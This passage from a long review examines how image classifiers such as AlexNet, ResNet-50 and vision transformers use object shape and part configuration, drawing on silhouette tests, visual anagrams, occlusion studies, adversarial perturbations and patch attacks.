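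The researchers generated 16,000 outlines of circles and squares in many sizes and positions, and retrained AlexNet on 80% of them. It misclassified 1.7% of the remaining outlines after restricted retraining and 1.0% after unrestricted retraining. AlexNet could have learned either that a circle is round as a whole or that every short piece of its outline is curved.

The test images were four large squares with sides made of small half-circles, and four circles with edges made of small corners. AlexNet classified all four squares as circles. It classified the circles as squares, except for two whose corners were very small, perhaps because it blended those corners into a smooth curve. VGG-19 gave the same answers, and unrestricted retraining did not change AlexNet's.

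This shows which cue the networks learned when both were available, but not whether they could have learned the other one. Baker and colleagues therefore trained networks on circles and squares made of various elements, so that the elements no longer indicated the answer. After this training, many more of the networks' answers matched the overall shape. But further tests found no sensitivity to how the elements were arranged, and the researchers suspect that the networks were using some other statistical property of the elements.

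### Animals put back together the wrong way

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature*, used silhouettes of animals. They cut each animal in two along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. These "Frankenstein" figures have the head and legs of a real animal, but on the wrong sides of the body. People did worse on them, while the CNNs were hardly affected. Changes to the networks' training and architecture meant to make them more like the brain did not make them as sensitive to the arrangement of parts as people are. Elder warned in a York University announcement that this difference from human vision could be dangerous in practical applications.

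Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this method. First, flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing. If the lower half of a turtle seen from above is nearly symmetric, for example, a network is not wrong to give the same answer before and after the flip. Second, a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in configuration. These weaknesses make the test less sensitive, but they can't explain why people detected the change and the networks did not.

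### Other relations between shapes

The problem could be broader than the arrangement of an object's parts. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on three relations that people find easy, and then tested whether the networks could apply them to new figures:

- **Same or different.** Do two irregular outlines have the same shape? After restricted retraining on 20 such shapes, AlexNet was right 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Unrestricted retraining helped with the familiar shapes, but performance on new shapes was close to chance.
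- **Enclosure.** Is a dot inside or outside the only closed figure among scattered pieces of contour? Restricted retraining failed. Unrestricted retraining reached 74%, which fell to about 66% with new kinds of figures, and follow-up tests indicated that the networks weren't using enclosure itself.
- **Number of sides.** Does the polygon that contains a red dot have more sides than the other one? With all weights free to change, the networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but were at chance with six to ten.

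People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and applied them to new figures without difficulty.

These results are good evidence that the networks did not learn an abstract concept of "same" or "more", but recognising an animal by its configuration requires much less abstraction. A dog's head is almost always at one end of its body and its legs are underneath, so a network could learn the arrangement as a concrete pattern. Failure on polygons is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the layout of a dog.

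Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, measured distances between a network's internal responses instead of retraining it. Two pictures are far apart if VGG-16 responds to them very differently, and this distance can be compared with how different the pictures look to people. When a large figure consists of small ones, such as a circle made of little squares, people find a change to the large figure more noticeable than a change to the small ones. A VGG-16 with random weights showed this global advantage, but a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet did not.

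Changing the large figure moves many of the small ones to new places, so it may alter more pixels. An untrained network could respond to that alone, so the effect doesn't show that training destroys a natural sensitivity to global shape. The absence of the effect after training is more informative, because it indicates that the trained network's features put relatively little weight on the large figure.

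The same researchers also tested the Thatcher effect, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright but fairly normal when the whole face is inverted. They measured it as

Thatcher index = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

Here d_upright is the distance between the network's responses to the normal and altered faces when both are upright, and d_inverted is the same distance when both are upside down. In each pair, one picture has the eyes and mouth the right way up and the other has them upside down. A network that responded to each eye regardless of its surroundings would give an index of about zero, so a clearly positive index requires features that combine a part with at least some of the face around it.

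VGG-16's index was positive in some middle layers but slightly negative in the last two. In a network of the same kind trained to recognise faces, the index rose from layer to layer and stayed high. A CNN can therefore learn how parts should fit into their surroundings if its training task requires it, although the features responsible might cover only an eye and the skin around it.

### One set of pieces, two animals

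Doshi and colleagues use pairs of pictures they call visual anagrams, which require neither silhouettes nor retraining. The same 16 square pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

They produced the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. Each step works as follows:

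1. The model estimates the noise in the current picture, given a description of the first animal.
2. The program rearranges the 16 squares in a fixed way, and the model estimates the noise in the rearranged picture, given a description of the second animal.
3. The program puts the second estimate back into the original order, combines it with the first, and removes a little of the noise.

After many steps, the picture shows one animal as it stands and the other when its squares are rearranged. Every description specifies a painting with a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so the surface texture provides little information about which animal is shown. Each picture is 256 pixels wide, and each square is 64 pixels wide. The nine categories are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf, and the main test has 72 pairs.

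The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model recognises both animals:

CSS = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ f(x_i) = y_i and f(x′_i) = y′_i ]

Here x_i and x′_i are the two pictures in pair i, y_i and y′_i are their correct categories, f gives the model's answer, and the term 1[…] is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Guessing among nine categories gives 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that processed each square separately and didn't use their arrangement would score 0, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same answer and so never get both right.

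The researchers tested 86 pretrained models, among them these:

| Model | Training | CSS | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Category labels | 3% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | Category labels | 1% | 1 |
| BagNet-33 | Category labels | 6% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 17% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 24% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 (ViT) | Images without labels | 61% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images paired with text | 78% | 56 |

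People saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by noise, and chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues show the human score as a line in a chart, without a number, and report that the best models come close to it.

Because a model must get both pictures in a pair right, the differences in score look larger than they would for single pictures. If success on one picture were independent of success on the other, a CSS of 17% would correspond to 41% accuracy on single pictures, and a CSS of 78% would correspond to 88%. Even a model with a low score can have some sensitivity to configuration. ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right, where guessing would give about one, so it must have had some information about how the pieces were arranged.

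That information could come from the seams between the squares. Two adjoining squares might form an ear in one picture, and the ear would disappear when the squares moved apart. A network could then recognise both animals from local contours, without using the whole body. BagNets test this possibility because their small patches cover the seams as well as the insides of the squares. They score close to chance, even though BagNet-33 classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so contours up to 33 pixels wide are not enough. This result doesn't rule out somewhat larger features, such as an 80-pixel feature that covers a whole ear and part of the head across a seam but is still much smaller than the animal.

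### Where the arrangement enters the computation

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14 to find out how far apart the relevant pieces are. This ViT divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of 14-pixel patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch use only the patches up to one or two steps away, or only those further away. The classification token could still use every patch.

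The CSS fell sharply, especially in the middle layers, when the patches could use only their neighbours, but it hardly changed when they could use only more distant patches. The same restrictions had less effect on the label-trained ViT-B/16, which has a much lower CSS. Doshi and colleagues conclude that high scores depend on long-range interactions in the middle of the network.

The two restrictions also remove different amounts of information, which could explain part of the difference in results. A radius of two steps up, down or sideways covers at most 13 of the 256 patches, so limiting a patch to its neighbours removes about 95% or more of its sources of information, while limiting it to distant patches removes only about 5% or less. "Long-range" here means more than two patches away, which is about 28 pixels, or an eighth of the image's width. The experiment is good evidence that the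 model combines information from beyond each patch's immediate neighbourhood, but it doesn't show that the information has to come from the far end of the animal.

A different analysis, which also works for CNNs, compared a model's internal responses to the two pictures in a pair. It used 60 pairs of each of three kinds: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming different animals, and different pieces forming the same animal. If the pieces determine a model's response, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces should produce similar responses, but if configuration determines it, the responses to two wolves made from different pieces should be more similar.

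EVA-CLIP G/14, a large ViT trained on images with text, has a CSS of 78%. In its early layers, the similarity between two pictures depended mostly on whether they shared pieces. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal began to resemble each other more, and by the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, the pieces remained the stronger influence through the last layer.

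Across all the models, the CSS correlated at 0.80 with the category's influence on the last layer and at −0.70 with the pieces' influence. These correlations are partly expected, since a model that gives two wolves the same label must usually represent them similarly near its output. The layer-by-layer results are more informative because they show that even a model with a high CSS starts with local pieces and combines them later.

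In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) followed this process by separating information about each patch's position from information about its content. Models with a high CSS still represent the position of each patch accurately in the deeper layers, while their representation of its content changes to reflect its context. A patch of dark paint could then count as part of a leg because of what surrounds it. Removing the influence of context in the middle layers again made the CSS collapse.

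### Do models with a high score have other advantages?

Doshi and colleagues compared the CSS with four other tests. One measures accuracy on noisy images, and another how far a model relies on the object and not the background. A test of phase swaps information about the positions of an image's component waves, which largely determines where its edges are. Critical-band masking measures which range of spatial frequencies a model needs to recognise objects. The researchers also calculated the correlations with shape bias, in a version that takes the number of correct shape answers into account:

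| Test | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Object over background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Dependence on phase | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Critical-band masking | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The CSS was the better predictor in all four cases, with the largest difference for backgrounds. The background result makes sense if models that represent the whole animal are also better at separating it from its surroundings. But the models with the highest scores also tend to differ from the others in training data and method, and either could improve several abilities at once, so the correlations don't show that sensitivity to configuration makes a model robust to noise. Many of the 86 models are also variants of the same few designs, so they aren't 86 independent pieces of evidence.

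### How much the studies disagree

The silhouette studies and the anagram tests conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly used different networks. Baker and colleagues based their 2018 conclusion on AlexNet and VGG-19, and the later retraining experiments added ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also does poorly on the anagrams. The high scores come mostly from ViTs trained either without labels or with text, which hardly existed at the time of the first silhouette experiments.

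Both methods' results are harder to interpret when the pictures are unfamiliar to the model. A CNN trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing because it has seen very few, even if it can represent global shape. The anagrams look like paintings, and a model trained on varied web images has probably seen more paintings than one trained on ImageNet, which may explain some of SigLIP's lead over ResNet-50. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with a low CSS can often recognise one of the two pictures, so style alone can't explain their failures.

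The number of anagrams is less of a concern. With 72 pairs, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers therefore tested all 86 models again on 1,440 pairs, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. But the larger set is still limited to pairs of animals that a diffusion model can make from the same 16 squares, and these may not represent the ways in which real objects differ. A test with nine animals also can't show how well a model uses the configuration of a chair or a bicycle.

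Recent work on how networks separate an object from its background, or figure from ground, also limits what the early studies can show about newer networks. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2018 that CNNs treat an object's outer contour like any other edge because they don't make this separation. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent ViTs it tested use shape cues to tell figure from ground. The result held for models trained with labels, without labels and with text. It also held for randomly generated shapes, so familiar outlines can't explain it. The study found no sign that the models use symmetry. Separating figure from ground gives the outer contour the special role it seemed to lack in earlier networks, but it doesn't require knowledge of how an object's parts are arranged.

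Deep networks can therefore represent the configuration of an object's parts, but CNNs trained on ImageNet labels make little use of it, even when they are accurate on photographs. Switching to a transformer isn't enough to fix this, since the standard label-trained ViT-B/16 scores only 24%. But label training doesn't always produce the weakness, because versions of the same ViT that encode the relative positions of patches reach 51%. Even a model with a high CSS may rely on the fur or the muzzle in an ordinary photograph, because a single part is often enough to identify the animal there, unlike in an anagram.

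## What happens when parts of an object are hidden?

Occlusion, the hiding of part of an object behind something else, can test which features a network needs to recognise the object. For example, if a network can often recognise a dog from its muzzle alone, covering the muzzle would show whether it can also recognise the dog without it.

### Sliding a grey square over a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to map the important regions of a photograph for a CNN similar to AlexNet:

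1. Cover a square region of the photograph with grey.
2. Record the probability that the network now gives to the correct class.
3. Move the square and repeat until it has been everywhere.
4. Draw a map in which each point shows the probability with the square at that position.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" tested whether a network used the object or only its surroundings by covering parts of each image with a gray square. In the paper's three examples, the probability of the correct class dropped when the square covered the object. When it covered a Pomeranian's face, the most likely label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, one of the network's last feature maps responded most strongly to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on a wheel. So a strong response to a feature inside a network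 doesn't prove that the label depends on that feature.

The size of the square limits what such a map can show. Suppose a network scores an image for "dog" by adding 4 points if at least one eye is visible, 3 points for the nose, and up to 6 points for fur. The fur score is proportional to how much of the dog's flank, which measures 120 by 90 pixels, is visible. The eyes are too far apart for a 30-pixel square to cover both.

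| Evidence | Points when fully visible | Largest loss, 30-pixel square | Largest loss, 90-pixel square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nose | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fur | 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The nose looks most important on the map made with the small square, although it contributes least. The map made with the large square shows the correct order of importance, but covering the whole face with that square lowers the score by 7, and the map doesn't show how much of that drop is due to the nose.

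Covering an eye with the small square has no effect because the eyes are redundant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the same problem with two inputs, i_1 and i_2, and an output that stops rising once their sum reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, so each looks unimportant. Covering two regions at a time would solve this case, but an image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches and more than a million triples.

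*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) looks for minimal sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the network's confidence in the full image, then removes patches from those sets one by one. If confidence collapses at once, the network needs those patches together, whereas if it stays fairly high, each patch contributes separately.

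### The cover is part of the picture

A square used to cover part of an image is itself an unfamiliar object, and its edges can affect the classifier's answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out 16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. When half of the patches were black, ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first.

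This bias can make occlusion maps unreliable. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that covers different combinations of an image's regions and scores each region by its effect on the classifier's answer. When they repeated it on ResNet-50 with eight cover colours, the top-scoring regions agreed across colours only a little more than randomly chosen regions would. Retraining the network on images with missing patches reduced the bias, but a map of the retrained network doesn't necessarily describe the original one.

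Researchers can leave patches out of a vision transformer's input without filling the gaps with a substitute colour. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small ViT kept its original answers with much more of the image missing, and its wrong answers were usually related to the right ones.

A black surround can make a classifier fail even when the whole object is visible. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shrank photographs to 128 pixels across and put each in a corner of a black 224-pixel image. ResNet-50 classified only 5.4% correctly, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-S, a ViT of about the same size. Both networks received the same small pictures, so the loss of detail probably explains only part of ResNet-50's failure.

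The colour of the cover affects people too, but differently. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered parts of 80 photographs with identical stripes, coloured black or to match a colour from the object or the scene. The 165 participants saw a striped photograph for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered one, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right in 93.0% of trials without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. The older CNN designs did worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. Two of the three transformers did worst with scene colours, as people did, but the differences were small.

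The stripes hid the same pixels in every version, so the different results can't come from different amounts of missing shape. An older CNN does worse when a black cover hides part of an object, partly because of the cover itself.

Inpainting, which replaces the cover with a plausible continuation of its surroundings, removes most of this artefact. Chandler and Mingolla (2016), in *Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition with Deep Neural Networks*, found that an ordinary CNN's accuracy fell to chance as occlusion increased, and that training on occluded images only slowed the decline. A CNN with added steps that located the covers and filled them in was nearly as accurate with more than 81% of the pixels covered as with none. The visible pixels must therefore have contained enough evidence to identify the objects. But inpainting has a drawback as a test of whether a classifier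 needs the hidden part, because a good program might fill a gap in a dog's face with a new eye.

Realistic occluders avoid the artificial look of a grey square, but they add features of their own. A cat in front of a car adds fur and ears to the picture, so the network has to recognize the car despite both the hidden parts and the misleading features.

### People and networks looking at the same hidden objects

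Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, used 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. Two to four unrelated pasted-on objects, such as animals or furniture, covered part of each vehicle, hiding 60 to 80% of it in 77% of the pictures. The 25 participants had unlimited time to type the name of the object marked by a red box. The researchers trained the networks only on unoccluded vehicles.

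| | Nothing hidden | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |

The human accuracy figure is probably too high. Zhu and colleagues left out 5,359 of the 24,700 usable responses because they matched none of the five categories or more than one. If all of these counted as errors, human accuracy would be about 73%, which is still higher than the networks' accuracy. Counting them all as errors is too strict, though, since the participants didn't know the categories.

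An addition to AlexNet meant to restore missing information raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on vehicles behind uniform masks. It didn't improve accuracy when real objects covered the vehicles, so gains on uniform masks may not carry over to realistic ones.

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, compared people with newer networks on natural occlusion. They took images of 23 kinds of object, mostly animals, from videos in which other things really were in the way. Twenty people each classified 200 images from a set of 552, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst relative to others on the same images. They trained the networks further on unoccluded images from the same collection. The last column gives the accuracy with more than half hidden as a share of the accuracy with nothing hidden:

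| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84% |
| Swin-B (transformer), best version | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 82% |
| DeiT-B (ViT) | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 86% |
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% | 91% |
| ResNeXt-50 (CNN) | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 78% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 77% |
| VGG-16 (CNN) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 73% |

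Swin-B came within three percentage points of people even on the most heavily hidden objects. With 184 images per level, a gap that small could be due to chance. VGG-16, which was also in the 2019 study, was still about 25 points behind people, so Swin-B's better result seems to come more from progress in networks than from easier pictures.

On their full test set, Kassaw and colleagues found that increasing occlusion reduced all the models' accuracy at about the same rate. Transformers were more accurate than the other models on partly hidden objects mainly because they were already more accurate on fully visible ones.

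The shape of the cover made a bigger difference. Kassaw and colleagues also covered objects with grey boxes or with grids and slanted lines. Swin-B recognized objects behind large boxes almost as well as people did, but it fell clearly behind them when the same amount of grey formed thin lines. In a second experiment, covers made of elements up to 4 pixels wide hurt Swin-B much more than people, while elements 16 pixels wide affected both about equally.

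A box hides whole parts and leaves the others intact, while a fine grid leaves some of every part visible but interrupts nearly every local contour. The results therefore suggest that people are better than classifiers at combining pieces of contour across gaps, which would require fairly large features. Another, more technical explanation is that Swin-B starts by cutting the image into 4-pixel patches, and a fine grid overlaps almost all of them.

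### Dropping patches at random

Naseer and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out a random selection. With half of the patches hidden, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50. With 90% hidden, the larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly.

These patches match the ones that a ViT uses, which might give it an unfair advantage. Naseer and colleagues therefore shifted the mask so that it no longer lined up with the network's patches, and in another test they removed single pixels. The ViTs still did better than the CNNs, though one large ViT did noticeably worse with the shifted mask. With much larger patches, from a 4 by 4 grid, the gap between ViTs and CNNs narrowed considerably.

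Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, repeated the test with a modern CNN, ConvNeXt. They used 5,000 images, about 97% of which the networks below classified correctly when nothing was removed. For the last column, they used the attention of another ViT to locate the salient foreground, then removed the patches that contained half of it.

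| | Half of 16-pixel patches dropped | Half of 8-pixel patches dropped | Half of the salient foreground dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 1% | 45% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89% | 58% | 93% |
| ViT-B | 89% | 40% | 85% |
| Swin-B | 93% | 88% | 93% |

ConvNeXt-B did as well as ViT-B with 16-pixel patches and better with 8-pixel ones, so the large gap of 2021 was not a general difference between transformers and CNNs. Removing half of the foreground hurt ResNet-50 far less than removing half of the patches at random. Salient patches tend to lie together and can cover a small part of the picture, so removing them creates fewer false edges. The black checkerboard left by random removal probably hurt ResNet-50 more than the missing information did.

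The standard training of Swin and ConvNeXt includes random erasing, which overwrites rectangles in the training images and so can make artificial covers familiar. Plain ViTs can be much more sensitive to such covers. On Kassaw and colleagues' full test set, ViT-B correctly classified 80% of the unoccluded images and 66% of those with up to half of the object behind something real, but only 37% when black boxes hid a similar share.

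Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, filled the hidden parts of images with patches from another photograph instead of black. This makes the task harder because the added patches contain evidence for the wrong class. Swin lost much less accuracy than ConvNeXt models of the same size, so modern transformers and CNNs do differ somewhat, but more in how well they ignore irrelevant patches than in how well they handle missing ones.

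### Masks with an optimised outline

A sliding square has a fixed size and shape. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, let an optimisation program choose the outline of the mask. It describes the outline as a sum of 2K + 1 terms,

F(t) = Σ c_k · e^(ikt), for k from −K to K

where t runs once around the shape and the numbers c_k determine its form. With K = 1 the outline is an ellipse, and higher values allow finer detail. Everything outside the outline turns black. The program then adjusts the c_k step by step to reduce

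L = −log p(correct class) + λ · (share of the image kept) + a penalty for jagged outlines

The first term rewards a mask that leaves the network confident, the second rewards a small one, and λ sets the balance between them.

For ResNet-50, the final mask kept 3.95% of a picture of a racket and 1.68% of a picture of a candle, leaving only the candle's flame and wick visible. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, these areas equal squares about 45 and 29 pixels wide. In the feature-scrambling experiment, fields larger than roughly this size brought little further benefit.

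Like a single crop, these masks show which parts of an image are sufficient for the network's answer, but not which are necessary. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) demonstrates the difference with two patches that are each sufficient for the same answer. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient region usually keeps one patch and discards the other, although the network responds to both.

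Wang and colleagues also reversed the objective and looked for a small region whose removal changes the label. Hiding the teeth and dorsal fin of a great white shark, 26% of the image, changed ResNet-50's label to "hammerhead". Hiding a boxer dog's face, 11% of the image, changed the label to "basenji", another breed. The network needed these parts to tell similar classes apart, but the rest of the image was apparently still enough to identify a shark or a dog.

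The outline of a mask can influence the network's answer. Wang and colleagues used the same method to create plain shapes with no photograph inside, and when K was above 20, most of the networks they tested recognised over 96% of these shapes as the intended class. They therefore recommend masks with simpler outlines, with K at about 6. Even with these simpler outlines, a mask that seems to isolate a racket's head may help the network a little because the mask has a similar shape.

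### Redundant fragments or a completed shape?

A classifier could tolerate occlusion because it has many separate clues, or because it infers the hidden parts and recognises the completed object. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. For example, a network could average 49 local scores, regardless of where in the image each comes from, with every score favouring "dog" over "cat" by 2 points. If half of the positions are covered and favour neither class, the average lead falls to about 1 point, and the network still answers "dog".

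A network's internal responses provide some evidence about whether it completes partly hidden shapes. People see a partly covered disc as a whole disc behind something, so they find it hard to pick out among displays that show the same shapes uncovered. Jacob and colleagues looked for a similar effect in VGG-16 by comparing distances between its responses. In every layer, the responses to occluded and unoccluded versions were further apart than the responses to displays with an equivalent difference in the flat pattern. This is the opposite of the human effect. It is evidence against completion in an older CNN, but it doesn't show whether Swin completes hidden shapes.

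Some researchers have suggested that completion requires recurrent connections, which feed a network's later responses back into its processing. In *Beyond core object recognition*, a recurrent network reached human accuracy on occluded objects and an ordinary CNN did not. However, *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* notes that few earlier studies compared networks of similar design that were fully trained on occluded images. Swin-B has no recurrent connections and still came close to human accuracy in the 2024 benchmark, so recurrence doesn't seem to be essential for high accuracy.

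Rearranging an image tests more directly whether a classifier relies on redundant fragments or completes the whole shape, because only a classifier that relies on fragments should cope fairly well when they change places. Lee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on photographs that contained patches from other photographs, and it became as good as Swin at ignoring such patches. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 82.1% for the smaller model, and accuracy on photographs of objects behind real obstacles rose slightly, from 40.4% to 42.6%. But the training also made ConvNeXt less sensitive to shuffled patches, so it had probably learned to use separate fragments better rather than to reconstruct the hidden parts of the object.

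## What do adversarial changes and filtered noise reveal about feature scale?

When researchers crop, shuffle or cover a picture, they choose in advance what to change. They can instead use a network's weights to calculate which small change would disrupt its answer most. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, and its pattern indicates which features the answer is most sensitive to. Noise limited to certain spatial frequencies is a less precise probe, but researchers can also use it on people, for whom they can't do this calculation.

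### The most harmful small change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, define the adversarial perturbation of an image x with the correct label y as

τ* = argmax ℓ(f(x + τ), y), over all changes τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε

f is the network, and ℓ is the loss that training reduces, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. ‖τ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 4/255, no value may change by more than 4 of 255 brightness steps, a difference people can hardly see. No program can try every possible change, so attacks approximate the maximum in many small steps, as in the projected gradient descent that Karjauv used.

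A very simple classifier shows why such a faint change can have a large effect. Suppose the score of the correct class is a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1, s = Σ w_i x_i. The most harmful change lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

ε · Σ |w_i|

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and ε is 4/255, an adversarial change lowers the score by about 2.4 points. Random noise of the same strength would typically change it by only 0.006 points, because most of the small effects cancel. Deep networks behave roughly like weighted sums of pixels when the changes are very small.

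A perturbation therefore shows which features are easiest to change, and these may not be the features that contribute most to normal recognition. Suppose a network gives a photograph 10 points for the outline of a dog and 2 points for a faint pattern in the fur. Erasing the outline would require large changes to many pixels, so a change within the limit might remove only half a point. A change of the same size could reverse the faint pattern, turning 2 points for "dog" into 2 points against it, a loss of 4. The perturbation would consist almost entirely of fine pattern, even though the outline supplied 10 of the original 12 points.

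### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks are vulnerable to adversarial changes because they use "non-robust" features. According to the summary in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), these features predict the class in the training data, but a small change to the image can alter them. On this view, the network makes a mistake because it responds to a pattern that usually goes with the wrong class and that people don't notice.

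A feature that a network uses can be as small as one pixel. In a 2020 experiment described by Dujmović and colleagues, Malhotra and colleagues added a single pixel to each of a set of small photographs to indicate its category. Networks trained on these pictures classified them by that pixel and ignored everything else. This dataset was artificial, but ordinary photographs also contain some evidence that people miss. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving faint detail that people are unlikely to recognise. The best of their 48 ResNet-50s still classified about 9% of these pictures correctly on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

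Adversarial training is meant to make such features useless. At each step, the program computes perturbations for the current network and trains it to give the correct label despite them. A pattern that a tiny change can reverse no longer helps reduce the loss, so the network has to rely on features that are harder to alter. The table shows four of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks. The last column gives the average share of its accuracy that each network kept when only the lowest 10 to 40% of frequencies remained.

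| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Shape bias | Kept with low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 18% | 0.21 | 63% |
| Stylised images only | 60% | 12% | 0.81 | 56% |
| Adversarial, small changes | 72% | 66% | 0.45 | 74% |
| Adversarial, changes eight times larger | 55% | 53% | 0.72 | 78% |

The adversarially trained networks recognised almost nothing from high frequencies alone. This may explain why perturbations computed for such networks tend to look less like noise and more like pieces of objects. If fine patterns no longer affect the network's answer, an attack has to change coarser structure, such as an edge or the dark area around an eye. But an eye is only part of an animal, so a perturbation that people can interpret does not show that the network uses the whole animal.

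The network trained on stylised images had the highest shape bias of the four and was the easiest to fool. A preference for shape in conflict images is therefore not enough to protect a network from small perturbations.

### Confining the change to a small region

Attackers can also restrict a change to one part of the image. In the weighted-sum example, a square 50 pixels wide contains about 5% of the pixel values, so each value would have to change about 20 times as much to have the same effect as a perturbation of the whole image. Patch attacks therefore usually don't limit how much each value can change, which makes the change easy to see.

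Averaging can give such a patch a lot of influence. If "dog" scores 2 points higher than "toaster" at 48 of a network's 49 locations, a lead of more than 96 points for "toaster" at the remaining location is enough to give "toaster" the higher average.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, tested how the effect of a patch depends on its size and position. They took ten published patches, each 50 pixels wide and optimised for one class, and also shrank them to 25 and 10 pixels. They pasted these patches into the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on a grid with steps of two pixels, and recorded how a standard ResNet-50 classified the results. They ran roughly 110 million of about 19 billion possible combinations. The table gives the results for the "plate" and "electric guitar" patches, using only images that the network classified correctly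 without a patch. Any change of label counts as a success, even if the new label is not the patch's own class.

| Patch width | Share of image | Label changed at some position (plate / guitar) | Label changed at a random position (plate / guitar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5% | 84% / 94% | 39% / 32% |
| 25 pixels | 1.25% | 79% / 82% | 19% / 19% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% / 71% | Not reported for this network |

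At a random position, the 10-pixel "plate" patch changed the label that a smaller network, ResNet-18, gave to 18% of images. The difference between the best position and a random one is large partly because the best one is found by search. Many photographs are close to the boundary between two labels, and a program that tries thousands of positions has thousands of chances to change the label. Srivastava and colleagues had already found that moving a crop by one pixel can change the label without any attack.

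The benchmark also doesn't separate the effect of the patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. When Kimhi and colleagues used a separate program to find the object and put the 50-pixel "plate" patch on it, the success rate rose from 39% to 46%. The occlusion maps suggest that a plain grey square would probably also do more harm on the object than elsewhere, but the published results don't include one. Shrinking a patch also makes its pattern up to five times finer, so it may no longer match the features it was optimised to activate. The results show that changing 0.2% of an image can be enough to alter the label, but they don't show that ResNet-50 normally recognises objects from 10-pixel features.

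### Pasting one natural object into another picture

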